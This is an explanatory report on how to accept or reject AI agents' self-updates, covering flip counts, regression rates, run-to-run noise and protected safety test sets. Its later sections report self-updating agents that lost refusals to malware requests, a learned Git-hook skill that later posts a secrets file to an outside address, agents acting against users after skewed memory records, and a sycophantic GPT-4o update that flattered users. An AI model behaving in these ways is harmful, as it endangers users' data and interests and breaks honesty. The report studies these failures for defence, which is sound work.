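# Gating an AI agent's self-updates: capability gains, regressions and acceptance criteria

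## Self-updates, gates and backward compatibility

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Some agents also use the record of earlier tasks to propose changes to their own instructions, memory, skills, tools, code or weights (the numbers a language model learns in training). Such a change is a self-update if it is meant to persist into later tasks. A gate is the automatic or human procedure that accepts or rejects a self-update.

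Gates matter because an update can raise an agent's average score and still break things the agent used to do correctly, possibly including safety behaviors such as refusing a harmful request or leaving alone a file it has no permission to touch. A gate that checks only the average lets such an update through, but forbidding all breakage risks blocking most of the useful updates as well. Nearly all the practical questions about gates therefore concern how much breakage to allow.

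### What a self-update changes

In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) define a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience, in order to perform better in future. The change has to last, so an agent that follows a user's instruction for only one conversation has not updated itself. Gao and colleagues also look for some learning that the agent starts on its own, though they treat full autonomy as an aspiration and include partly autonomous systems.

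The prompt, the standing text that the model reads before every task, is the easiest part of an agent to change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several well-known systems that change memory and skills instead. ExpeL extracts reusable insights from past attempts, Voyager builds a library of executable skills, and A-MEM revises old memories when new experiences arrive. Gödel Agent modifies its own implementation. Other systems retrain the model's weights, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success.

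These targets differ in how easily a person can inspect a change. A reviewer can read an edit to a prompt or a skill document line by line. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on acceptance rules, points out that knowledge stored in the weights can't be supervised this way. A readable edit can still have a large effect, because the model reads its prompt on every task and one new sentence there can change its behavior on all of them.

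An update's effect also depends on how the agent uses its content. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between storing information and giving it power to influence later behavior. The same text may be harmless as temporary context, unsafe as a permanent memory, and worse still once the agent has turned it into a rule for using its tools. So a gate that inspects an update for harmful content can miss ordinary content that has gained more authority over the agent's behavior.

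### One cycle, from proposal to replacement

The incumbent is the version of the agent now in use, and the candidate is its proposed replacement.

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a full update cycle modeled on software releases. The current agent first works through a fixed set of development tasks while the system records every action, tool call and error. Automatic checks then mark each task as passed or failed. Where no automatic check exists, a separate language model without access to the agent's prompt or code grades the run against a written rubric. Diagnostic scripts count the failures by symptom, such as "invalid tool arguments". The system uses these counts to write exactly one candidate version and a short note listing the symptoms the change should fix.

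The candidate then attempts the same tasks as the incumbent, and the gate compares the two versions task by task. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise, the system discards it and keeps the old one. The next cycle starts from whichever version was kept, so later updates build on any mistake the gate accepted.

According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), SkillOpt, which edits a single document of written skills, saves a candidate only if its mean score on a set of test cases is strictly higher than the current document's. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this rule, known as greedy acceptance, near-universal among self-evolving agents. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents: From Digital Programs to Physical-World Intelligence* (2026) describes a stricter system in which a candidate must pass separate gates for improvement, safety, provenance (where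 the change came from) and compatibility. The system keeps the records of rejected candidates as counterexamples.

Chen and colleagues separate usefulness from permission more sharply. In their formal version of the loop, each candidate has a score for how useful it looks and, separately, the safety and authorization evidence that the system requires before adopting it. The system can always choose to make no update. They write that a candidate that did well on its test has "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse". They also caution that passing the safety checks shows compliance only with the checks that someone thought to include, which may leave out things that users care about.

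### Stability and plasticity

A gate has to manage the tension between stability, which is keeping what a system has learned, and plasticity, which is its capacity to learn more. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the name "stability-plasticity dilemma" to his 1980 work on how brains learn. A brain needs a good deal of both. For example, people can learn to recognize a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting the faces of their family.

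The early formulation covered more than forgetting. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, asked how a system can resist environmental fluctuations that don't affect its success, yet adapt quickly to changes that do. He called this goal "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". In one of his examples, from experiments on reaching, an adult's sense of how to reach for a visible object seems fixed but adapts rapidly when the adult puts on prisms that invert the view. Depth perception adapts similarly when an optical device alters the usual relation between depth cues. These examples raise the question of what prevents memory that can change this fast from changing just as fast in response to meaningless signals.

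Later work named the two ways of getting the balance wrong. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place them at opposite ends of one continuum. With too much plasticity, a neural network suffers catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old. With too much stability, it suffers entrenchment, in which the items it learned first become so fixed in its weights that it barely learns later ones. *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2*, a later paper in Grossberg's line of theory, notes that the dilemma predates discussion of catastrophic forgetting and presents the dilemma as a problem of balancing fast learning with stable memory.

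Carrying the idea over to self-updating agents takes some care. An edit to a prompt overwrites no synapses and no weights, so the mechanism behind catastrophic forgetting need not be at work at all. What carries over is the balance. A gate that accepts everything leaves the agent's old abilities at the mercy of each new proposal, and a gate that accepts almost nothing entrenches the first version that happened to work. Grossberg's point about meaningless fluctuations carries over as well, since a candidate can score a little higher than the incumbent by luck, and a good gate should not react to that. (The balance also depends on how an agent produces its updates in the first place, and some training methods yield candidates that break less.)

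### Backward compatibility

Software engineers face a form of the same problem when they update a program that other programs depend on. Those programs usually connect to it through an application programming interface (API), the set of commands that one program offers to others. An update is backward compatible if whatever relied on the old version still works with the new one. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a widely used convention for numbering releases, uses the version number to show compatibility. Going from 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 means a compatible bug fix, going to 2.4.0 means new functionality that breaks nothing, and going to 3.0.0 means that code written for version 2 may fail. Google's *Backwards compatibility*, a set of design guidelines, describes APIs as contracts with users and says that a minor release must not break their existing code, but it also notes that it is not always clear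 whether a change is compatible.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, brought the idea to machine learning, with a user's expectations taking the place of the old software. They imagine a doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then ships a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about these patients, because she has stopped double-checking the system's predictions for them.

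From this, Bansal and colleagues derive two definitions. An update is "locally compatible" with a user if the new version is right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. The stricter definition, "globally compatible", requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was, regardless of the user's trust. They consider global compatibility a nice ideal but hard to achieve in every case, so they instead score an update by the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Engineers of ordinary software at least aim to break nothing in a minor release, but those updating a learned system have to decide how much breakage to accept, and where.

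Software, as well as people, can rely on a system's old behavior. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a finance department that scans receipts with text-recognition software and checks the results against a list of spoofed company names, among them "G00gle llc." with zeros in place of the letter o. An update improves the software's overall accuracy but makes it more likely to read those zeros as letters. If it does, the fraudulent name comes out as "Google llc.", which is not on the list, and the receipt goes through. An agent's components depend on one another similarly. A skill may assume that a tool returns its output in a certain format, and a permission check may assume that the agent phrases its requests in a certain way.

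Srivastava and colleagues also separate this problem from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old tasks while learning new ones in sequence. In their setting the task stays the same, but the new version fails on individual cases that the old one handled. Engineers call such a loss a regression, a term unrelated to regression in statistics.

### Four outcomes and two denominators

To find regressions, an evaluator has to run both versions on the same test items and compare the results item by item. If each run ends in a pass or a fail, every item falls into one of four groups: both versions pass, both fail, only the candidate passes (a positive flip), or only the incumbent passes (a negative flip). *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on updating image classifiers, uses these flip terms. Wang and colleagues call the same two outcomes wins and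 regressions.

A made-up case will serve as the running example in later sections. An evaluator runs both versions on 1,000 tasks. The incumbent solves 700 of them and the candidate solves 730. Behind those totals are the following counts:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent right** | 650 | 50 (negative flips) |
| **Incumbent wrong** | 80 (positive flips) | 220 |

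The link between flips and accuracy takes two lines of algebra. Write *a* for the number of items that both versions get right, *b* for negative flips, *c* for positive flips and *N* for all items. Then:

- incumbent accuracy = (*a* + *b*) / *N*
- candidate accuracy = (*a* + *c*) / *N*

Subtracting the old accuracy from the new cancels *a* and leaves (*c* − *b*) / *N*, so the change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. Here that is 8% − 5% = 3 percentage points. *FastFill* (2023), a paper on upgrading image-search systems in stages, states the same identity in words.

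The identity also shows that the two totals alone don't determine how many tasks the candidate fixed or broke. If the incumbent scores 700 and the candidate scores 730, the candidate could have fixed 30 tasks and broken none, or fixed all 300 of the incumbent's failures and broken 270 tasks that used to work. A greedy gate treats these two cases, and every case in between, the same.

Researchers divide the number of negative flips by one of two totals. Yan and colleagues divide by all test items, which gives a negative flip rate of 50 / 1,000, or 5%. Wang and colleagues, like Zhang, divide by the items the incumbent got right, which gives a regression rate of 50 / 700, or about 7.1%. The compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues is one minus the regression rate, or about 92.9% here.

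The negative flip rate is the regression rate multiplied by the incumbent's accuracy, so either figure can be converted into the other. The negative flip rate gives the share of all work that will newly go wrong, while the regression rate gives the share of previously reliable work that is no longer reliable, which is closer to what the doctor in the hospital example would want to know. The gap between them is large when the incumbent is weak. If it solved only 100 of the 1,000 tasks and the candidate broke 50 of those, the negative flip rate would still be 5%, but the regression rate would be 50%. A rule that tolerates "at most 5% regressions" accepts the candidate in the running example if the denominator is all tasks, but rejects it if the denominator is the tasks the incumbent solved.

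The running example also includes 200 separate items that test safe behavior, of which the incumbent passes 196 and the candidate 195. The candidate fixes 2 items and breaks 3; both versions pass 193 and both fail 2. The 3 broken items are safety regressions, meaning negative flips on items that test safety. Because the incumbent passed nearly every item, the choice of denominator hardly matters here, and both rates are about 1.5%. Pooling the two sets would hide the safety loss, since total passes out of 1,200 rise from 896 for the incumbent to 925 for the candidate. This is a reason to keep safety items in a protected set, a group of test items on which the gate tolerates few or no negative flips.

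### The gate's two errors

In the running example, greedy acceptance accepts the candidate based on its results on the 1,000 tasks. A rule that allows no decline on the safety items rejects it because its score on those items fell by one, from 196 to 195. Which decision is right depends partly on a value judgment about how many fixed tasks would make up for a broken safeguard. It also depends on how strong the evidence is, because the test items are only a sample of the work the agent will meet, and its accuracy on that sample may differ from its accuracy on the work as a whole.

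Under any given standard of improvement, a gate can accept an update that is not a real improvement (false acceptance) or reject one that is (false rejection). ZayxShawn uses the term "harmful commits" for false acceptances that lower the agent's true accuracy. In milder false acceptances, the agent changes without getting better, and people and programs that relied on its old behavior have to adjust but gain nothing from the change.

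The harm from wrongly rejecting an update is harder to see than the harm from wrongly accepting one. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks a week and the running example's rates hold for all of them. If the gate accepts the candidate, about 500 tasks a week that used to succeed will fail, and about 800 that used to fail will succeed. Rejecting it forgoes a net gain of 300 successes a week until a better candidate turns up. Accepting it after a month of further checks still forgoes four weeks of that gain. Users are likely to notice the 500 new failures, but the 300 missing successes won't appear in any complaint log, so a cautious gate can seem less harmful than it is.

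Testing also takes compute. One comparison in the running example takes 2,400 runs, 1,200 for each version, though a system that stores the incumbent's results can avoid up to half of them. Each run may be a long task with many model calls, and most loops produce many candidates. Less testing gives the gate weaker evidence, which makes a false acceptance or a false rejection more likely. The harm from a false acceptance is the hardest of these effects to put on a common scale, because 3 broken safety items out of 200 could be three clumsy refusals or three deleted databases.

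## Measuring what an update breaks

An evaluator with both versions' results can easily count negative flips, but identifying which ones the update caused is much harder, because a language model that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once. The first researchers to count flips could mostly ignore this problem because they worked with image classifiers, which normally give the same label every time they process the same image.

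### Flips between equally good models

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. Both copies had 78.3% accuracy on the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one copy with the other therefore introduces errors on about 5.2% of the images, called negative flips, and corrects errors on as many others. Upgrading from AlexNet, a much older and weaker classifier, to ResNet-152 still produced 3% negative flips.

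To compare negative flip rates across tasks of different difficulty, Yan and colleagues also calculated the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. For the two ResNets, the expected rate is 78.3% × 21.7%, or about 17%, and the actual rate of 5.2% is roughly 31% of that. In the running example, the expected rate is 70% × 27%, or 18.9%, and the actual rate of 5% is about 26% of that. A candidate that makes few errors has little room for negative flips, so a low raw rate may only mean that the candidate is strong.

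Retraining a language classifier can also break items it used to get right, whether or not the new version is better overall. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) retrained the language model BERT on four tasks, changing only the random seed. Accuracy moved by less than one point on every task, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of the items flipped from right to wrong. Switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy at spotting duplicate questions by 0.35 points, while 2.82% of the items flipped from right to wrong, about eight times the gain.

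### Updates to language models

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the count to models that generate text. They fitted each old model and its successor to a task by training a small set of extra weights for each, then compared the two. The table gives their results on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The last column is the negative flip rate divided by the old model's accuracy.

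| Task and update | Accuracy, old to new | Negative flip rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| HellaSwag, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% to 71.5% | 10.5% | 15% |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8% to 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 32.4% to 69.8% | 2.5% | 8% |
| GSM8K, Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% to 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| GSM8K, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 26.7% to 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
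| GSM8K, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% to 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that updates with smaller overall gains bring more negative flips. That is a problem for self-updates, which are often expected to gain only a point or two. But the pattern depends partly on whether negative flips are counted as a share of all problems (the negative flip rate) or only of those the old model solved (the regression rate). On GSM8K, the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 has the lowest negative flip rate of the four updates but the highest regression rate, because Phi 1 solved so few problems.

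On tasks without a single right answer, evaluators must decide how large a drop in score counts as a negative flip. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries of dialogues by their word overlap with human-written ones and counted any drop. Llama 2 scored lower than Llama 1 on 49% of the dialogues, although its average score was slightly higher. Two equally good summarizers would also each score lower about half the time, so a count of every drop is little evidence that an update broke anything.

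Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips for five later updates, all between models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their "negative flip rate" is what this report calls the regression rate. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, each new version missed between 25% and 29% of the questions the old version had answered correctly. Gemma 2 missed 25% even though it scored 14 points higher than Gemma 1.1. The regression rate varied far more on GSM8K, from a low of 2.6% (Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3) to a high of 23.6% (Mistral v0.2 to v0.3). On two sets of programming problems, it ranged from 10% to 25%.

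Some of those losses probably came from questions the old version had answered correctly by luck. On GPQA, a science exam with four options per question, the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the regression rates ran from 29% to 47%. If both versions guessed on every question, the new one would be expected to miss three quarters of those the old one got right.

### Separating change from noise

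In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) accounted for luck by asking each model every question ten times. The study used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, and compared Llama 3 with 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 3. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, which made their word choices partly random. Each version's score on a question was the share of its ten answers that were correct.

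To decide whether a question's score had really changed, Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than the imprecision of the test would explain. The calculation has three steps:

- The measurement error of one version is SD × √(1 − *r*). SD is the spread of its scores across questions, and *r* is its reliability, estimated by checking how well the scores from five of the ten answers match the scores from the other five.
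- The error of a difference between versions is *S* = √(error_old² + error_new²).
- The reliable change index is (new score − old score) / *S*. Above 1.96 the question has reliably improved, and below −1.96 it has reliably deteriorated. If the errors follow a bell curve, noise alone crosses one of these lines 5% of the time.

For the Llama pair the two errors were 0.058 and 0.062, which gives *S* = 0.085. Suppose Llama 3 answered a physics question correctly 9 times out of 10 and Llama 3.1 answered it correctly 6 times. The index is (0.6 − 0.9) / 0.085, or about −3.5, a reliable deterioration. If Llama 3.1 had been right 8 times, the index would have been about −1.2, which counts as no reliable change. (For Qwen, *S* was 0.055, but since scores move in tenths, both pairs need a shift of at least two answers out of ten.)

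Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen, but both updates also caused regressions. Cacioli reports that the updated Llama model did reliably worse on 10.3% of all questions and reliably better on 11.0%, while the updated Qwen model did reliably worse on 12.7% and reliably better on 15.3%. Most of the remaining questions could hardly have shown a change, because both versions got them right every time or wrong every time.

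For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared these verdicts with the usual method, a single run at temperature 0, in which the model always picks its most probable next word. (Evaluators call this a greedy run, which is unrelated to greedy acceptance.) Of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, 179 (42%) did not flip in the single runs. The physics question above would probably be one of them, since a model that is right 6 times out of 10 will often be right on its greedy run too. Of the 329 questions that did flip, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. The paper's abstract describes this 25% as a share of the unchanged questions, but the 83 questions are only about 5% of that group.

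These error rates assume the index is correct, but it reports changes too readily for questions of middling difficulty. It uses one value of *S* for every question, and that value is small largely because so many questions had no noise at all. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores will differ by two or more answers out of ten in about 50% of comparisons, and the index would count each of these differences as a reliable change even though nothing has changed. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise is uneven but considers the single value conservative, because estimating the error separately by difficulty produced even more reliable changes. For these questions, the binomial arithmetic suggests the opposite. This doesn't overturn the main finding, because at least half of the reliable changes in each pair were shifts of five answers or more, which would occur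 only about 4% of the time if both versions answered the question correctly half the time.

Cacioli also ran a permutation check, shuffling the version labels 1,000 times and counting the reliable changes in each shuffle. For Qwen, 95% of the shuffles produced at most 299 changes in a given direction. The 306 actual improvements exceeded that number and passed the check, but the 254 deteriorations did not.

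That failure is probably weak evidence of whether the breakage was real. The numbers are consistent with a shuffle that swaps the labels on all ten of a question's answers at once, which turns an improvement into a deterioration but never removes the change. Each shuffle would then split the same 560 changed questions into two groups of about 280, and chance would put the 95% mark at about 299. This check can detect a lopsided split, but deteriorations can't pass it in any update that improves more questions than it breaks. The problem with the Llama result is that its figures conflict. The paper compares 270 deteriorations with a mark of 229, which is a pass, but the reported 10.3% of 2,000 questions is only 206, which would fail.

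The study also covers only two updates of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on one multiple-choice exam. Its results may not hold for today's leading agents, which are far larger and do much longer tasks. Comparing the old version with a second run of itself would test breakage more directly, and several groups have now done this with agents.

### Agents that disagree with themselves

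Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran coding agents repeatedly with nothing changed. They also swapped the harness, meaning the system prompt, tools and context management around the model. Those are the parts an agent can most easily rewrite for itself, so a harness swap is a fair stand-in for a large self-update. On 45 hard programming tasks, two identical runs disagreed on 13% of the tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also gave 13%, and swapping the model gave 26%. (These figures count flips in both directions.)

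The same study includes a newer and stronger model, Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The model solved 36, 35 and 35 of the 45 tasks in three identical runs, and comparing the runs in pairs gave 6 flips in 135 comparisons. With a year-old release of Claude Code, it solved 34 tasks, with 12 flips in 135 comparisons. The old harness might have changed which tasks the model solved while barely changing the total, but flip counts also vary between runs of the same setup. When Liu and Han removed the model's file-editing tools and ran that setup twice, they counted 16 flips and then 7.

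Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the noise. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, two configurations were identical through the first attempt at each task, so their first attempts should have matched. At temperature 0, the first-attempt result still flipped on 11.5% of 980 tasks with one model and 12.7% of 820 with another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces such differences to how servers round numbers and batch requests. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and the small difference then grows into a different approach to the task. Across the paper's 60,000 runs, an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

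Better models can still give inconsistent results when a task is repeated. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave agents three tries at each task. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 80.8% to 91.3%, while the share solved all three times rose only from 70.8% to 75.2%. The share solved in some tries but not all therefore grew from 10.0% to 16.1%. Consistency also varies widely between agents. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that the share whose score changed ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another.

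Noise inflates the regression rate in particular, because its denominator contains only items the incumbent passed. A task that the agent solves half the time has an even chance of being included, and then an even chance of failing the next run even without an update. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that where the benchmark had recorded a success, repeat runs tended to be worse than the recorded one. In the Llama comparison, 105 of the 187 analyzed questions on which Llama 3 scored at least 0.8 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli attributes part of this to scores drifting back toward the middle.

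The closest measurement of self-updates is in *The Regression Tax*. Tank and Nama (2026) had AI systems write libraries of skills from an agent's own failures, then ran the agent with and without them on office tasks. Across 18 combinations of model, library and benchmark, the skills fixed 553 tasks and broke 324, and every combination broke at least one. They ran each condition only once, so an unknown part of both totals is noise. The larger effects are harder to attribute to noise. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheet tasks, for example, one library fixed 59 and broke 16. With a weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, another library fixed 45 and broke 41, and a rerun without skills might give a similar result.

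Tank and Nama also read the records of 81 regressions on questions about financial documents. In 59 of them, a skill's procedure led the agent to misread its inputs, for instance by taking figures from the wrong table. In another 14, the agent never opened a skill, and Tank and Nama attribute these regressions to the short skill descriptions in its prompt. So a test set that covers only the tasks a new skill is meant for will miss some regressions.

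### A procedure for measuring breakage

An evaluator should start by running both versions on the same items under the same settings. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a paper that scores how chatbots behave in conversation, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had become worse than 4.6 at holding back advice, but the two versions had only four test scenarios in common. On matched data, 4.7 did better than 4.6.

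The items should test the agent's finished work. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied systems that search for documents and then answer from them. After an upgrade to the search component, only 15% to 21% of the queries whose search results got worse also lost a correct answer, mostly because the system had already been answering the others wrongly. Grading should also allow for different wording. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) protected an agent's skills with checks on results and on key steps, such as removing duplicates before ranking documents. On hidden rewordings of the tests, the pass rate was 90.3% with these checks and 71.0% with checks that required an exact match to old outputs.

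The next step is to repeat the runs, starting with the incumbent. The two versions in the running example disagree on 130 of 1,000 tasks, or 13%, which is the same rate at which Liu and Han's unchanged agents disagreed with themselves on hard tasks. On their larger and easier set, however, one model's reruns flipped only 6% to 8% of results. The evaluator can't know which figure applies without rerunning the incumbent. If the 130 flips came only from run-to-run variation, they would tend to split about evenly between fixes and breakages, so a split of 80 to 50 suggests that the gain is real even if many of the individual breakages are not.

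The evaluator should then break the results down by domain. In Cacioli's study, Llama 3.1 improved in three subjects but worsened more often than it improved in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in three subjects and got worse in law. Drift toward the middle can't explain this, since it would affect the same subjects in both model pairs. Larger models show such reversals too. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* reports that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than its predecessor at holding back advice, a drop hidden by the overall trend.

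This table adds made-up domains and a rerun of the incumbent to the running example. The last column shows how many tasks the incumbent passed the first time but failed on the rerun.

| Domain | Tasks | Incumbent passes | Candidate passes | Positive flips | Negative flips | Lost on incumbent's rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 400 | 280 | 320 | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Web research | 400 | 270 | 283 | 25 | 12 | 13 |
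| Spreadsheets | 200 | 150 | 127 | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 730 | 80 | 50 | 34 |

Spreadsheet accuracy dropped from 75% to 63.5%, while the coding and web research figures are no worse than noise. The regression looks mild in the overall count, which shows 50 negative flips against 34 from a rerun alone.

To find out which spreadsheet tasks really broke, the evaluator can run both versions ten more times on the 28 that flipped, which takes 560 runs. Only the new runs should count, because the tasks were chosen based on the first runs, in which the incumbent may have been lucky or the candidate unlucky. Rerunning only these tasks won't find others that became less reliable without flipping, so the items that matter most, including those that test safety, need repeated runs from the start. Small average gains also take many runs to confirm. According to *Identical Runs, Different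 Results* (2026), the calculations of Bjarnason and colleagues imply about 9 runs of a 500-task benchmark to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

Finally, the evaluator should report churn, the share of items that changed in either direction, next to the average. Cacioli recommends this for every model comparison, and reporting fixes and breakages separately is even better. When Tank and Nama tested three skill libraries with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the financial questions, the library that fixed the most tasks (12) also broke the most (7), while the one that fixed the fewest (10) broke only 2, for a net gain of 8 tasks rather than 5. In the running example, the evaluator would report a gain of 3 points, with 8% of tasks fixed and 5% broken, compared with 3.4% lost when the unchanged agent was rerun. The spreadsheet losses would be listed separately.

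## Choosing the safety behavior to protect

A gate should give some test items more weight than others, which a flip count doesn't do. The candidate in the running example breaks 50 ordinary tasks and 3 safety items, and those 3 may matter more than the 50. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which behaviors belong in the protected set. Past updates are a good place to start because they show which safe behaviors agents have lost, including some losses that would have been hard to guess.

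### Safe behavior that self-updates have broken

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change themselves in four ways: retraining the model, accumulating memory, creating or importing tools, and reorganizing the workflow (the sequence of model calls that handles a task). For three of these, they compared safety before and after the change. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests of many kinds, and RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious code.

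| Route | System | Test | Safe before | Safe after | Lowest possible regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero, 14B | HarmBench | 64.8% | 57.0% | 12% |
| Model | Absolute-Zero Coder, 7B | RedCode-Gen | 31.3% | 0.6% | 98% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 45% |
| Workflow | AFlow | RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 84% |

The last column is calculated from the totals, which give the minimum number of requests each agent stopped refusing but don't show which ones. The AFlow agent refused 58 of the 160 requests before its update and 9 after it, so it must have stopped refusing at least 49 of the 58.

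Absolute-Zero is a training method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way on three sets of harmful requests, and safety fell in all 12 comparisons. The smallest drop, under 3 points on 300 requests, could easily be luck, but 12 drops out of 12 are hard to explain that way. SEAgent, another self-trained system, which operates a computer, avoided phishing sites before training but no longer did so afterward.

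SE-Agent's model weights never changed, but it wrote down strategies from its own attempts at 50 ordinary software problems. With those notes in its prompt, it refused only 87 of the 160 malware requests, down from 159. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised refusals only to 107.

A second memory experiment needs more cautious interpretation. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past dealings with customers, patients and investors, then a new request. With the records, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, for example by granting refunds nobody had asked for, compared with none without the records. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the experiment shows how skewed feedback can affect an agent but provides little evidence of how often agents would collect such feedback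 on their own.

The AFlow result is a reason not to rely on a reviewer to read each update. AFlow searched for the workflow that solved the most programming problems and selected one that makes three independent attempts, then picks the best. Nothing in that design looks unsafe, but when the user asked for malware, the last step tended to pick the most complete program, which was also the most harmful.

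The tool experiments didn't measure how safely the agents behaved beforehand. Agents that built a tool for one task and reused it on a more sensitive one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best model refused to import it only 7.28% of the time. The agents may never have had the safe behavior, so these serious failures aren't evidence of regression. The same model's refusal rate rose to 69.0% when it was asked to assess a project's safety first. A protected set can preserve a behavior like this only after an update has introduced it.

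Any long block of text might weaken refusals, which would also explain the SE-Agent result. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. On a test of harmful web-browsing tasks, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length, the share was 38%. So the content of the experience weakened refusals, probably because notes on how to get things done push an agent toward acting and contain nothing about when to stop.

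*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a different failure, in which a saved skill turns an innocent request into a harmful one. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves work. The hook sends local settings files to a team address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard hooks on a new machine, and the agent writes one that posts a file of secrets to an outside address.

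Mao and colleagues ran 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method through a mix of malicious and harmless tasks. They then wiped everything except the skill library and gave each agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had written unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Learning skills also raised success on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a gate based only on task success would have kept many of these libraries.

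When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5% on average. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmless experience was enough to cause damage. The results probably differ because Zhao and colleagues tested their agents with harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues used ordinary ones. A protected set needs both harmful requests that the agent should decline and ordinary requests that it should carry out without adding anything harmful.

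### Losses that the tests missed

Companies that release new models face the same choice of what to protect, and their products have a longer record. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models that accept images and text, and later to their successors. GPT-5 refused much less often than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much less often than Claude Sonnet 3.5. Pixtral Large refused slightly less often than Pixtral 12B, while Qwen Omni refused more often than Qwen VL Plus.

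A drop in refusals may only mean that the newer model gives harmless answers where the older one declined. Here it was at least partly a regression, because human raters also found harmful answers more often in the newer GPT and Claude models, though Claude remained the safest family. The changes that Ford and colleagues state don't match the rates they give for each release, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size. Tracking only refusals, or only harm, would have missed part of what changed.

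Some regressions affect behavior that the tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished rolling out in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.
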